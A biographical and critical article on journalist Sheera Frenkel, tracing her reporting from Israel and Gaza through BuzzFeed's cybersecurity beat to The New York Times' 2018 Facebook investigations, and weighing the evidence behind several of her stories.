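# Sheera Frenkel: from Middle East correspondent to New York Times technology reporter

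## Reporting from Israel and the Middle East, 2005 to 2015

Sheera Frenkel is an American journalist who covers technology for The New York Times. With her colleague Cecilia Kang she wrote *An Ugly Truth* (2021), a best-selling book about the leadership of Facebook. She came to technology after ten years of reporting from Israel and the Arab countries around it. Her main employers and clients have been:

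- from 2005: various outlets as a freelancer in Israel, then The Jerusalem Post
- about 2008 to 2013: The Times of London
- 2010 and 2011, at least: McClatchy, an American newspaper chain
- from 2011 at the latest: NPR, the American public radio network
- September 2013 to 2017: BuzzFeed News, first as Middle East correspondent and later on cybersecurity
- since 2017: The New York Times

Frenkel's jobs with McClatchy, The Times of London and NPR overlapped. The Cairo Review's *Sheera Frenkel*, a contributor's note from those years, lists all three as her employers in Jerusalem. WNYC's *Sheera Frenkel*, a log of her appearances on the New York public radio station, lists her as McClatchy's special correspondent in February 2011 and as correspondent for NPR and The Times of London that August.

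### Working without a fixer

Frenkel grew up in Los Angeles, where, as she told the San Francisco Jewish newspaper J., she decided on journalism as a high-school sophomore and started writing for a local paper. After Boston University she moved to South America to work as a freelancer. In a 2021 Jewish Insider interview, *How reporting on the Middle East prepared one journalist to cover Facebook*, she recalled an editor there telling her that she could take only a few stories from South America but could commission far more from Israel, which was about to withdraw its settlements from the Gaza Strip and several more from the West Bank. Frenkel, then 22 or 23, left her suitcases with a friend in Argentina and moved to Israel, expecting to be away for six months. She never went back for them.

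Frenkel spoke Hebrew and Arabic, and she told editors that she could work without a fixer or a translator. Foreign reporters who don't speak the local languages usually hire a fixer, a local guide who translates, arranges interviews and knows whom to call. Fixers cost money, and the reporter hears every answer in someone else's words. The Jerusalem Post, an English-language Israeli daily, then hired her, gave her a press card and assigned her to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, where she got to know members and met the prime minister.

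Working as a special correspondent is a step up from selling single stories. The reporter files regularly for one organisation, usually on contract, and can often work for others if her clients don't object. Frenkel's had little reason to, since a London daily, a chain of American newspapers and a radio network were hardly competing for the same audience. She also filled gaps in their coverage. Early in 2011 NPR sent its Jerusalem correspondent, Lourdes Garcia-Navarro, to cover the uprisings in Egypt and then Libya. John Felton, a former foreign editor who reviewed NPR's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians every quarter as an independent critic, wrote in *NPR Mideast Coverage* (2011) that this left the network "relying on freelancer Sheera Frenkel". Her stories in the WNYC log range from rocket sirens in Tel Aviv to a kibbutz that farms sturgeon for caviar.

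### White phosphorus in Gaza, January 2009

Her best-known story for The Times of London appeared on 5 January 2009, two days after Israeli ground troops entered Gaza. It concerned white phosphorus, a chemical that catches fire on contact with air and gives off dense white smoke, which armies use to hide moving troops. Burning pieces that land on skin keep burning, sometimes down to the bone.

Israel kept all journalists out of Gaza during the fighting, so Frenkel reported from Jerusalem. *Israel Rains Fire On Gaza With Phosphorus Shells* (Frenkel and Evans, 2009) relied on fairly thin evidence. Observers could see shells spreading "tentacles of thick white smoke" ahead of the troops at the edge of Gaza City, an unnamed Israeli security expert described how such explosions blind the enemy, and Israel had admitted using phosphorus in Lebanon in 2006. The reporters had no shell fragment, burn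 patient or official confirmation, so they wrote that Israel "is believed to be using" the shells. This hedge suits the evidence, though it doesn't identify who believed the claim, and the headline has no hedge.

They reported that a 1980 treaty bars phosphorus as a weapon in civilian areas, but that there is no blanket ban on using it as a smokescreen. Charles Heyman, a retired British major, told them that anyone who deliberately fired it at a crowd "would end up in The Hague". This account is accurate but omits that Israel had never joined the treaty's protocol on incendiary weapons, as Human Rights Watch pointed out within days. The group based its own case on older rules that bind every army, whether or not it has signed anything. Commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and they may not attack in a way that is bound to hit fighters and civilians alike. Firing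 smoke shells over crowded streets can break both rules, even if the army only wants a smokescreen.

For sixteen days the army denied using phosphorus and would not name the munition it had used. On 7 January a spokesman told CNN "with certainty" that there was none. The next day The Times of London published photographs of stockpiled phosphorus shells, and the army answered that they were "quiet" shells containing no phosphorus. On 9 January Human Rights Watch researchers on a ridge overlooking Gaza watched phosphorus shells burst in the air. By 12 January one hospital had taken in more than 50 patients with phosphorus burns, and a military spokesman "categorically" denied its use again.

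A military spokeswoman finally admitted on 21 January that the army had used white phosphorus, according to a dated list of the army's statements published with The Times of London's *Israel admits using white phosphorous in attacks on Gaza* (2009). The article quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Yigal Palmor, who said two days later, "Yes, phosphorus was used but not in any illegal manner." It also quotes an army spokeswoman who insisted that "there was never any denial from the beginning", and a defence official who said that everyone had known and that lawyers had studied the question at least a month before the army fired the shells.

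Frenkel and Evans were right about the phosphorus, but determining whether the army had used it lawfully required investigators in Gaza. Human Rights Watch researchers entered through Egypt three days after the main fighting stopped. They interviewed 29 victims, witnesses, ambulance drivers and doctors in Gaza, and found 24 spent phosphorus shells in homes and residential streets. A typical shell, set to burst in the air, scatters 116 burning felt wedges over an area up to 250 metres across. In the six attacks documented in *Rain of Fire*, the organisation's March 2009 report, phosphorus or the fires it started killed 12 civilians, seven of them children. Two of the dead were brothers who had been asleep in a classroom of a UN school sheltering about 1,600 people.

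Human Rights Watch concluded that the army had repeatedly and indiscriminately fired the shells over densely populated areas, and that this pointed to war crimes. Its strongest argument against the smokescreen defence was that an Israeli company made ordinary smoke shells for the same guns, which would have hidden troops without burning anyone. The researchers also found that no Israeli troops had been in the area during two of the attacks. The army declined to answer the group's questions in time, citing its own investigation. Human Rights Watch noted that bombs, missiles and ordinary artillery killed many more civilians in Gaza than phosphorus did.

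In one of the documented cases, on 4 January, the day Frenkel and Evans described in their first story, the army burst phosphorus shells over the edge of Siyafa, a village in northern Gaza, perhaps to mask its troops. Some of the phosphorus landed well inside the residential area. The two reporters had inferred the same use from the smoke, though they placed it at the edge of Gaza City.

In 2010 Frenkel won the British Press Award for Young Journalist. The trade magazine Press Gazette misspelled her name as "Frankel" in its list of winners but named her newspaper correctly.

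### The blockade document, June 2010

Israel had severely restricted traffic into Gaza since the Islamist group Hamas took control there in June 2007, and had always said that the aim was to keep weapons out. At the end of May 2010, Israeli commandos boarded a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza and killed nine activists, and governments around the world began to press for an end to the blockade. On 9 June, as Israel eased the restrictions slightly, Frenkel reported for McClatchy that the Israeli government had defended the policy on other grounds in a written statement that was part of a lawsuit.

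Gisha, an Israeli group that campaigns for Palestinians' freedom of movement, obtained the paper by suing the government for information about the blockade. Israel's high court upheld the suit, the government delivered its answer early in 2010, and Gisha passed it to McClatchy. In the passage Frenkel quoted, the government said that any country has the right to refuse economic relations with the other side in a conflict, or to "operate using 'economic warfare'". Gisha's director, Sari Bashi, said the papers proved that the blockade was collective punishment of Gaza's population.

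McClatchy's *Israeli Document* reported this under a headline stating that the blockade "isn't about security". It opened with the nearly as strong claim that the document describes the blockade "not as a security measure but as 'economic warfare'". The quoted passage does not support this denial of a security aim. It asserts a legal right to use economic pressure without stating the purpose of that pressure. A government can wage economic warfare for the sake of its security, by weakening an armed enemy that fires rockets at its towns. The denial came from Bashi, who had just fought the government in court, and the headline presented her interpretation as what the document said.

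The rest of the article makes a stronger case than the headline. According to figures Gisha compiled with the United Nations, the number of trucks carrying goods into Gaza fell from an average of 10,400 a month before the closure to about 2,500 a month in 2010. The range of permitted goods shrank from some 4,000 types to 40. Israel defended the ban on cement and metal by saying that Hamas could build bunkers with them, which is plausible. But the goods Israel newly allowed on 9 June included jam, fruit juice, spices, shaving cream and potato chips, which have no obvious military use. An unnamed Israeli spokesman also told McClatchy that the embargo could not end altogether "as long as Hamas remains in control", a political condition that searching for arms at the crossings could not satisfy.

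The statement, the list of goods and the spokesman's remark show that keeping weapons out cannot have been the whole purpose of the blockade. They would have supported the headline "Isn't only about security". Further down, the article makes a smaller error by presenting a quotation from the Palestinian economy minister in Ramallah as something "Hamas officials" said, though Ramallah was the seat of the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival.

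### NPR and the complaint from CAMERA

Her radio work drew closer scrutiny, partly because NPR had arranged for it. Felton raised one objection to her reporting in the first quarter of 2011. After a bomb at a Jerusalem bus stop killed one person and wounded about two dozen on 23 March, Frenkel summed up the clashes of the preceding weeks as "tit for tat violence". Those weeks had included the killing of five members of an Israeli family in a West Bank settlement, dozens of rockets and mortar rounds from Gaza, and Israeli air strikes that killed nine Palestinians. Felton thought the phrase made a dangerous escalation sound routine. He was right, though a staff-written story on NPR's website used the same cliché that day.

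That November, the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America (CAMERA), a pro-Israel monitoring group, criticised Frenkel's reporting much more harshly. NPR had dismissed the group's complaints as "partisan" years earlier, WNYC Studios reported. The new complaint concerned her report of 18 November 2011 on attacks against Arab sites inside Israel, which is still on the website of a member station, Public Radio Tulsa, as *Attacks Target Palestinians In Israeli Towns* (2011). Frenkel described a burnt mosque in the north, and a vandalised cemetery and a restaurant set on fire in Jaffa, on the edge of Tel Aviv. She interviewed two Jaffa residents at length. One, a Jewish protester named Tamar Avia, said that right-wing Israelis wanted "a purely Jewish state" and meant to "get rid of all Palestinians".

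CAMERA (2011) headed its reply *NPR Jaffa Story Alleges Israeli Plot to Eradicate Arabs*. That is unfair, since the allegation was Avia's and Frenkel attributed it to her. Several of the detailed points are stronger:

- **The cemetery.** Frenkel reported that graffiti linked the vandalism to Israeli settlers. The Jerusalem Post had quoted police who connected it to a football supporters' group and doubted that right-wing activists were responsible.
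- **The builder.** She said that the construction firm Bemuna, which sold flats in Jaffa only to Jews, specialised in homes in West Bank settlements. The firm's website spoke of housing for religious Jews "all over the country". CAMERA counted three of its five featured sites inside Israel's pre-1967 borders, and then named four.
- **What was missing.** Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and President Shimon Peres had both condemned attacks on Arab sites. Someone had thrown a petrol bomb at a Jaffa synagogue the day after the cemetery attack. The city was planning about 100 homes reserved for Jaffa's Arab residents. Frenkel mentioned none of this.
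- **The largest city.** She called Tel Aviv "Israel's largest city". Jerusalem had 773,000 inhabitants and Tel Aviv 403,700.

The last point is a plain error, and the text at Public Radio Tulsa still contains it uncorrected. The police doubts about the cemetery matter much more, because it was one of only three attacks that Frenkel described in any detail. CAMERA also objected that she had accepted Avia's claim that the term "Israeli Arabs" was a right-wing device for erasing Palestinian identity. Frenkel's wording supports this objection. She said that Avia "points out" the usage, which presents the claim as fact, although the left-leaning daily Haaretz and NPR's own hosts used the same term.

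The report is lopsided, though none of this amounts to a campaign against Israel. NPR aired its gravest accusation without a reply from anyone in the government or on the Israeli right. The only opposing voice was a Bemuna spokesman, who denied that there were ethnic tensions in Jaffa and refused to be recorded. The problem was familiar at the network. When Felton finished his reviews in 2014, after eleven years and 4,052 radio stories, he had found few factual errors of substance. NPR's *Fairness In Covering Israel And The Palestinians* reports that he told the ombudsman the usual fault was "sloppiness rather than bias," with stories including too few views or too little context.

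### Cairo and the rule of three or four

BuzzFeed News hired Frenkel in September 2013 as a Middle East correspondent based in Cairo, according to Adweek's *BuzzFeed Adds Two Foreign Correspondents*. By then the hopes raised by the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 were fading. She later told the Jewish Journal that many of the changes people had celebrated were gone by 2015, and that on return visits to Cairo and Gaza she heard the same wishes as before for jobs, rights and peace. She left the region in 2015, and BuzzFeed moved her to cybersecurity. She covered Israeli subjects more again after October 2023.

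Frenkel says she learned to check facts by reporting under the region's authoritarian governments. In Egypt, she told Jewish Insider, a reporter could not look up how many people in a city used the internet, or the condition of the water supply, because there were no current public figures. She assumed the government would not give her accurate information, so she looked for people inside the system who would. If one person told her that something had happened in their city, she had to "independently find three or four other people" who could confirm it before she went ahead.

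The four people must confirm the account independently, since four people repeating one rumour are no better evidence than one. If they do, the rule is sound for a country where officials lie or say nothing, and the phosphorus denials show that reporters can also need it in a democracy at war. It works less well where the official account is informative. Even if Frenkel had found four people in Jaffa who agreed about who had wrecked the cemetery, her listeners would still not have heard that the police suspected football supporters.

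## Cybersecurity at BuzzFeed News and the move to The New York Times

By 2015 Frenkel was ready to leave the Middle East, and her editor at BuzzFeed News was willing to let her move back to the United States. She recalled to J. that he also suggested a new subject, saying she had covered "real-life warfare" for most of her career, so "digital warfare would be natural for you". BuzzFeed News had no cybersecurity beat, and she started one in San Francisco.

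The editor's analogy fits part of the job. Hackers who work for a government have orders, targets and reasons to lie, as soldiers do. Frenkel has said that people in both fields speak different languages and often have unclear motives. But a reporter who reaches a bombed street can see the damage, while the evidence of an email break-in is in technical records that she usually can't obtain. Someone else, often a company that sells protection against hackers, has to find and interpret those records.

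### Fancy Bear and the 2016 election

Frenkel's best-known hacking story, published in October 2016, a few weeks before the presidential election, relied on the security firm SecureWorks. It profiled the Russian hackers whom the security industry calls Fancy Bear. That year, the group had broken into email accounts at the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and in Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Election Law Blog reproduced the passage in which Frenkel explained how SecureWorks had identified the targets.

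The hackers sent people a link to an imitation Google page at accounts-google.com instead of accounts.google.com. They disguised the address with Bitly, a service that shortens web links. Motherboard reported that the hackers made the links with two Bitly accounts and forgot to set the accounts to private. SecureWorks was already watching web domains that Fancy Bear used, and it traced one of them to a Bitly link and then to the account behind it. The account led to thousands more links, each containing the name and email address of its target.

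Phil Burdette, a researcher at SecureWorks, used Bitly's click records to work out the figures that Frenkel reported. The hackers had targeted 108 addresses at the Clinton campaign, where 20 people clicked, and 16 at the DNC, where four people clicked.

The first of these counts is inexact. The hackers made 213 links for the 108 campaign addresses, so some people must have received more than one, and Bitly counts clicks on links, not people. Engadget's *Evidence ties Russia to Podesta and Powell email hacks* (2016) gave the figure more carefully as 20 links opened. A click also doesn't prove that anyone entered a password. SecureWorks had already reported the targeting in June in *Threat Group 4127 Targets Hillary Clinton Presidential Campaign* (2016), which Motherboard called "somewhat overlooked". Frenkel drew attention to the findings and got a named researcher to explain them in plain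 language.

SecureWorks had only "moderate confidence" that the group operated from Russia and spied for its government. Later evidence supports the attribution. The Associated Press (2017) used 19,000 malicious links to reconstruct how the hackers stole the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, in March 2016, but SecureWorks had supplied those links too, so this was a fuller reading of the same evidence. A US grand jury's indictment in July 2018 provided more independent support by identifying Fancy Bear as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to a summary by East Carolina University.

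### ISIS online and Myanmar's first smartphones

Frenkel spent six months finding out how members of ISIS, the jihadist group that then held parts of Syria and Iraq, used the internet. She could observe much of this herself, and was surprised by how ordinary their conversations were. She said in The World's *How ISIS recruits online using encryption chat rooms and dating sites* (2016) that many of the channels were "just a bunch of dudes mansplaining the Internet to each other". She thought that 99 per cent of members probably did nothing more sophisticated than visit Facebook or Twitter now and then. A small minority used encrypted email, tools that hide a user's location, and dating sites. One user had lured a woman from Jordan to Syria through an Islamic dating site.

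The 99 per cent figure is a guess, and watching channels is a poor way to check it because an observer misses members who stay offline or hide well. Frenkel was more persuasive on the limits of the threat. She thought attackers had more likely relied on in-person meetings and cheap disposable phones than on anything online. She also said the group's online presence was "a gift for intelligence" because agencies could follow the traces. The same privacy tools, she pointed out, protect journalists and pro-democracy activists.

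Frenkel returned to foreign reporting with a story from Myanmar. In July 2016, she met Shar Ya Wai, a 19-year-old student who was buying her first smartphone in a Yangon shop, and kept in touch with her for the next eight days. BuzzFeed News published the story, *This Is What Happens When Millions Of People Suddenly Get The Internet*, after the US election. On the second day, Shar Ya Wai had 12 Facebook friends. On the fourth, she added a schoolmate who posted links to the teachings of anti-Muslim monks. She was soon in her first online arguments, unaware that she could block people.

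In 2011 a SIM card in Myanmar could cost more than $3,000, and less than 0.2 per cent of the population was online. By 2016 the World Bank estimated that about 20 per cent was online, or some ten million of the country's 50 million people. The United States had taken seven years to reach that level. A local marketing agency counted 9.7 million monthly Facebook users, nearly as many as were online, which helps explain why people used "internet" and "Facebook" interchangeably. But the Facebook figure probably includes many people more than once. One salesman charged $3 to open an account in any name, and customers who forgot their login details came back for another. Frenkel interviewed dozens of people, and all of them had more than one account. Freedom House later reported that more than a third of the population was using the internet.

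Frenkel also interviewed Ashin Wirathu, a monk who had been to prison for inciting violence against Muslims. He told her Facebook kept shutting down his pages. He kept opening new ones, had 190,000 followers on one account, and employed two people full-time to post for him. One of his admirers, a tour operator, showed her a photograph of ISIS beheading men in Iraq, whose caption called the victims Buddhists. Another post claimed that mosques across Myanmar were storing explosives. Police told her that they had found no such plot and that the story resurfaced every few months.

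Frenkel wrote that false stories about Muslims "have correlated with a surge" in protests and attacks. She reported that Buddhist mobs had killed more than 200 people in recent years and displaced more than 150,000 Muslims, and that 70 members of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had died in attacks in the past month. But she did not say how many false stories there were, and she gave no figures showing that attacks rose as the stories spread. The violence also began decades before Facebook arrived in Myanmar. Her evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Wirathu credited the internet with spreading his message and that Facebook was failing to keep him off its platform. A Facebook spokesman told her about plans to teach users about online safety but did not say how the company would confront fake news in Myanmar.

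### The Facebook task force

In 2016 "fake news" usually meant invented stories made to look like journalism. After Donald Trump won the presidential election on 8 November, critics asked whether Facebook had helped him by spreading such stories. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a conference that week that it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had affected the election. According to Refinery29 (2016), he wrote that Saturday that it was "extremely unlikely hoaxes changed the outcome", and that work to help users flag hoaxes had already begun.

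The following week Frenkel reported for BuzzFeed News that Facebook employees had formed an unofficial task force to question the company's role. Her sources were five employees, including engineers and managers. All five said their superiors had warned them against talking to the press and they feared for their jobs if she named them. The group had met secretly twice in six days and planned to write recommendations for senior management. It was reviewing whether Facebook put enough resources into handling users' reports of fake news, and whether the company could use its existing tools for detecting offensive content. Two managers said they had raised the problem earlier and been told that "top executives" were discussing it and taking it seriously. Facebook did not respond to her request for comment.

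One source gave the task force's membership only vaguely, as "more than dozens". Another said that the task force was still small, but that "hundreds" of employees had complained about the company's position in private chats. Other outlets could not give a more precise figure. The BBC repeated "more than dozens" in *Facebook’s fake news crisis intensifies* and got no answer from Facebook either, while Refinery29 changed the phrase to "over a dozen", a much smaller group.

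The sharpest quotation came from an engineer, who responded to Zuckerberg's remark by saying, "It's not a crazy idea." The engineer said Zuckerberg knew that fake news "ran wild on our platform during the entire campaign season". This contradicts Zuckerberg's tone more than his claim, because he was talking about fake news's effect on the election and the engineer was talking about how much of it there was. A story can reach millions of people without changing a vote, perhaps because most of its readers had already made up their minds. None of the five offered evidence about voters. BuzzFeed's analysis found that the top fake election stories got more engagement in the campaign's last three months than the top stories from 19 major news outlets combined, but engagement doesn't show whether the stories changed votes.

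The report prompted another engineer to contact Frenkel, and her follow-up complicated the picture of a few rebels facing an indifferent company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Has A Team Looking Into Getting Fake News Off Your News*, the official team responsible for the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees, had been working on the problem and had stepped up its efforts. The engineer said that people in many departments wanted to join the team and that some were looking at ways to verify official news channels. A Facebook official, who spoke on condition of anonymity, said the team was taking the problem seriously. The managers in the first story had heard much the same from their own bosses. Neither article gave a budget, a deadline, a count of fake stories removed or any other detail that would let readers check this claim. For nearly two years, Facebook had refused to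 tell reporters how many fake stories users reported or how many it took down.

Frenkel's five sources exceeded the three or four confirmations she had required in Egypt. They were good evidence for what they knew at first hand, which was that employees were meeting, what those employees wanted, and that they were afraid of their employer. They were much weaker evidence for the size of the group, since members of one circle may all repeat the same estimate. Employees who approach a reporter are also more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy. Gizmodo's *Facebook Employees Are in Revolt Over Fake News* offered some outside support. It reported that top-level talks about preventing fake news had been going on since May, and an anonymous source told Gizmodo that senior officials had heard plans for a News Feed update to identify hoaxes. This makes the dispute inside Facebook more credible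 but can't confirm the task force, and readers couldn't know whether the two outlets shared a source.

### The hiring by The New York Times

Frenkel moved to The New York Times in 2017, as she says herself, though some accounts date the move to around 2016. The memo announcing it, which Talking Biz News published, is dated only "Monday". Ellen Pollock was one of the two editors who signed it, and Bulldog Reporter's *Journalists on the move* (2017) listed her own arrival as business editor on 21 April. Bulldog Reporter listed Frenkel's move on 19 May. The memo said she would start "later this month", so it most likely dates from May, perhaps Monday the 15th.

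The New York Times editors hired Frenkel to cover cybersecurity from San Francisco alongside Nicole Perlroth, who had joined the newspaper's bureau there in 2011. They cited Frenkel's work on Fancy Bear, ISIS, Myanmar and Facebook. BuzzFeed News kept the beat Frenkel had started and hired Kevin Collier, a privacy and security reporter, as cybersecurity correspondent, according to Mic's *BuzzFeed hires 2 to build out cybersecurity AI coverage*.

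Frenkel was heavily pregnant when she joined and went on maternity leave almost immediately. When she came back, the reporter who covered Facebook was on leave to write a book, and her editors asked her to fill in for a couple of months. Jewish Insider wrote that the book was about Facebook, which is probably a mistake. Frenkel did not name the reporter or the book's subject in the interview, but the description fits Mike Isaac, who covered Facebook, Uber and Twitter for the newspaper, according to his Open Library biography. In September 2017, *NY Times tech reporter Isaac writing Uber book* (Roush, 2017) reported that Isaac was working on a book about Uber. It came out in 2019 as *Super Pumped*.

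Frenkel told Jewish Insider that she knew little about Facebook at the time and had few sources there, despite the task force story. The temporary job lasted for years and led to the 2018 investigation of the company's leadership.

### Hacking and disinformation as one subject

The assignment also raised the question of whether a cybersecurity reporter should cover misinformation, which means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows they are false. Frenkel said that she and her editor both found it fairly obvious that the subject was closely tied to cybersecurity, because governments use disinformation, or false and misleading claims spread on purpose, as a weapon in the same conflicts in which they use hacking. As an example, she described how Russian agents broke into the DNC's computers in 2016 (the interview says 2018), then used emails from the Clinton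 campaign to try to harm Clinton's candidacy.

Analysts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute had made a similar point in September 2016, while the hacks and selective leaks were still happening, describing them as a combination of "two different strains of security threats" that no one was sure how to counter (FPRI, 2016). A reporter who covered only the break-in would miss its purpose. The case is an awkward example of disinformation because the stolen emails were real, but leaking real documents to damage a candidate can still be part of an influence campaign.

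A better example appeared in the month The New York Times hired Frenkel. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described how hackers had stolen documents from a journalist critical of the Russian government, altered them and released them as a leak. The changes made it look as though Russian opposition and anti-corruption activists had taken foreign money. At a workshop that June, the Pulitzer Center said the leak was 95 per cent real and 5 per cent false. The theft made the false claims believable, so exposing them meant investigating both the hack and the changes. The same operation had targeted more than 200 people in 39 countries. The researchers found strong similarities to Fancy Bear's methods but "no smoking gun", as Just Security put it.

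Hacking and false claims usually call for different evidence and different remedies, which is an objection to treating them as one subject. To trace stolen data, investigators need records such as the Bitly links. To check a claim, they need evidence of whether it is true, and it may not matter who first made it. Fact-checking is also no use against a leak of genuine emails. Frenkel gives separate advice for each problem. In the Jewish Journal's *Cybersecurity correspondent talks tachlis about tech*, she recommends a password manager, a program that creates and stores strong passwords, as protection against hackers. To avoid spreading false claims, she tells people to pause and check the source before sharing. When friends posted during the pandemic that people without masks would go to jail, she phoned them to explain what the law said.

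Her argument therefore applies best to governments that steal and deceive in a single campaign. It applies much less to her later reporting on Facebook, where people often shared false stories they believed. The rumour about explosives in Myanmar's mosques, for example, spread without the use of stolen passwords.

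## The Facebook investigations and the book with Cecilia Kang

In November 2018 The New York Times published *Delay, Deny and Deflect*, the investigation that made Frenkel known for her coverage of Facebook. Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues described how Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, had handled the scandals of the previous three years.

Five reporters worked on the article for six months and interviewed more than 50 people, including executives, lawmakers and lobbyists. Most spoke anonymously because they had signed confidentiality agreements, lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation. Frenkel told the Jewish Journal that once the team had a fairly solid picture of what Facebook knew about Russia, the reporters met their editors to decide which points needed more detail or corroboration, a process that took months.

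### What Facebook's leaders knew about Russia

In the spring of 2016, a Facebook expert on Russian cyberwarfare saw that Russian hackers seemed to be probing the accounts of people connected to the presidential campaigns. He told his boss, the security chief Alex Stamos. Months later, Stamos's team found accounts linked to the hackers that were offering journalists material from the Democrats' stolen emails. Stamos told the company's general counsel and, acting on his own, had a team find out how far the Russian activity went. Facebook then had no policy on disinformation and no one assigned to look for it.

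Stamos took the findings to Zuckerberg and Sandberg in December 2016. Sandberg was angry and said that investigating without approval had left the company legally exposed, but she and Zuckerberg decided to expand the work. In early 2017 the larger group wanted to publish a paper. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who ran Facebook's public policy, warned that Republicans would accuse the company of siding with the Democrats if it implicated Russia further. Four people recalled that Sandberg agreed with him. The paper came out in April without the word "Russia".

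That September, Sandberg and her deputies insisted that Stamos make a blog post about the Russian activity less specific. In the published version, Facebook disclosed about $100,000 of spending on some 3,000 ads but said little about the fake accounts or the posts that had spread without advertising. Stamos and the general counsel were more open with the board's audit committee, and the directors then questioned Zuckerberg and Sandberg harshly. "You threw us under the bus!" Sandberg yelled at Stamos the next day. In October, Facebook acknowledged that nearly 126 million people had seen the Russian posts.

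The article accuses the two leaders of having "ignored warning signs and then sought to conceal them from public view". On Russia, it has much better evidence for concealment than for ignoring warnings. It doesn't show that either leader knew about the hackers before December 2016, and once they knew, they expanded the investigation. In the April paper and the September post, however, Facebook told the public less than its own investigators wanted to say.

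### The campaign against critics

Facebook had hired Definers Public Affairs, a Washington firm founded by veterans of Republican campaigns, to monitor press coverage, and it expanded the firm's work in October 2017. Definers shared offices and staff with a conservative news site, NTK Network, which ran dozens of articles attacking Google and Apple. Few people read the site, but larger conservative outlets such as Breitbart often picked up its stories.

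In the summer of 2018, Definers also sent reporters a document that presented George Soros, the liberal financier, as the hidden force behind a broad movement against Facebook. Soros is a Jewish survivor of the Holocaust and the subject of many antisemitic conspiracy theories. He had called Facebook and Google a "menace" that January. Definers urged reporters to look into his financial ties to members of Freedom from Facebook, a coalition of the company's critics. An official at his Open Society Foundations said the foundations had supported two of the groups Definers named, but not the coalition or any campaign against Facebook.

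Meanwhile, Facebook was itself complaining of antisemitism. That July, protesters from the coalition held up signs showing Zuckerberg and Sandberg, who are both Jewish, as two heads of an octopus encircling the globe. A Facebook official alerted the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, which condemned the image the same afternoon. An early version of The New York Times' *Delay, Deny and Deflect* (2018) described Facebook as "persuading" a Jewish civil rights group to cast criticism as antisemitic. A later version changed this to "lobbying". The weaker word is fairer, since the league said its own experts evaluate every report it receives.

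### Facebook's reply and its later admissions

Facebook responded the next day. Its *New York Times Update* (2018) denied that it had been slow to investigate Russia "at every turn". Facebook said it had shut down accounts linked to APT28, also known as Fancy Bear, before the election. It also said no one had discouraged Stamos from investigating afterwards, which Stamos himself had confirmed on Twitter. Facebook said it had left Russia out of the April paper because the US Director of National Intelligence was better placed to identify the source, and that a footnote in the paper had cited a government report on Russian activity.

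The footnote is a fair addition, and the article should have mentioned it. But the reply does not deny that Kaplan objected to naming Russia or that Sandberg shouted at Stamos. It also repeats an earlier admission that Facebook was "too slow to spot Russian interference". In a statement carried by Bloomberg News' *Facebook board defends how Zuckerberg, Sandberg handled crisis* (2018), the board similarly said that it had pushed Zuckerberg and Sandberg to move faster, but that it was "grossly unfair" to suggest that the two had ignored the interference or tried to prevent investigations.

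Facebook's account of Definers changed more. In its first reply, the company said it had just ended the contract and had never asked the firm to write articles or spread misinformation. It admitted that Definers had encouraged reporters to look into who funded Freedom from Facebook, but called the suggestion of an antisemitic attack "reprehensible and untrue". Fortune (2018) reported that Sandberg denied knowing what the firm had been doing.

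Less than a week later Elliot Schrage, the outgoing head of communications, took the blame in a memo. He confirmed that Facebook had asked Definers after the January speech to find out whether Soros had a financial motive, according to CNN's *Outgoing Facebook exec takes the fall for targeting George Soros* (2018). Sandberg now acknowledged that the firm's work had gone into materials presented to her and that a few of her emails had mentioned it. The Holmes Report (2018) noted that Schrage also admitted his team had asked for negative stories about competitors, though he still denied ordering fake news.

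At the end of November, The New York Times reported that Sandberg herself had asked staff whether Soros was shorting Facebook's stock, or betting that its price would fall. The company confirmed this (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Researched George Soros on Sheryl Sandberg’s Orders, Says Report*). Facebook added that the research was already under way when she sent her email, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sheryl Sandberg asked staff to research George Soros’ finances, Facebook says*. In a letter to Soros's foundation, the board called her request "entirely appropriate given her role as COO" (Stampler, 2018, *Facebook’s Board Wrote Soros’ Foundation A Letter Fully Supporting Sheryl Sandberg*).

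By December, the dispute about Soros was mostly about motive. As the board argued, a company may reasonably ask whether a prominent critic stands to profit from a fall in its shares. Sending reporters a document alleging his secret influence is harder to defend, because it feeds an old conspiracy theory whatever the sender intends. Definers said the document was accurate and drew on public records. Nothing in the article shows that anyone at Facebook meant it as an attack on Jews.

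Frenkel told the Jewish Journal that Facebook had responded as the headline described, first delaying, then denying and finally deflecting. "Delay" is a poor description of Facebook's rebuttal, which it published within a day, but it does fit the company's handling of Sandberg's email about Soros, which it confirmed only after the newspaper had found out about it.

### Loyal employees as sources

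Frenkel took over the Facebook assignment at a good time to find sources, because so many employees were upset about the 2016 election. She told Jewish Insider that her best sources were "quite loyal to the company" and talked to her because they thought it could do better. Little, Brown, the British publisher of the later book, quotes a review that describes the informants as "mostly disgruntled former Facebook staff".

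Both descriptions can be accurate, since an employee who warns the company for years without effect may well leave disgruntled. Loyal sources have less reason to invent a scandal. But people who wanted changes will mostly remember the warnings that a superior dismissed, and they may never have seen the ones that led to action. As with the task force story, they can also describe meetings they attended more reliably than they can explain why Zuckerberg or Sandberg made a decision.

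### Three honours for teams

Frenkel shared three honours for the newspaper's 2018 coverage of Facebook, and none was for "Delay, Deny and Deflect" alone:

- **George Polk Award for National Reporting.** Long Island University's *LIU Announces Winners of 70th Annual George Polk Awards in Journalism* names the staff of The New York Times as the winner, for a series on how Facebook and other social media companies had maximised profits and misled regulators and the public.
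- **Gerald Loeb Award, Investigative category, 2019.** UCLA Anderson, the business school that runs the awards, lists ten reporters for "Facebook, Disinformation and Privacy", among them Frenkel, Kang and Carole Cadwalladr, a British journalist who had investigated Cambridge Analytica.
- **Pulitzer Prize for National Reporting, finalist, 2019.** The newspaper's staff was a finalist for its work on Facebook and other technology companies, with contributions from Cadwalladr. One biography of Frenkel gives the year as 2018, which is when the articles appeared.

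### *An Ugly Truth*

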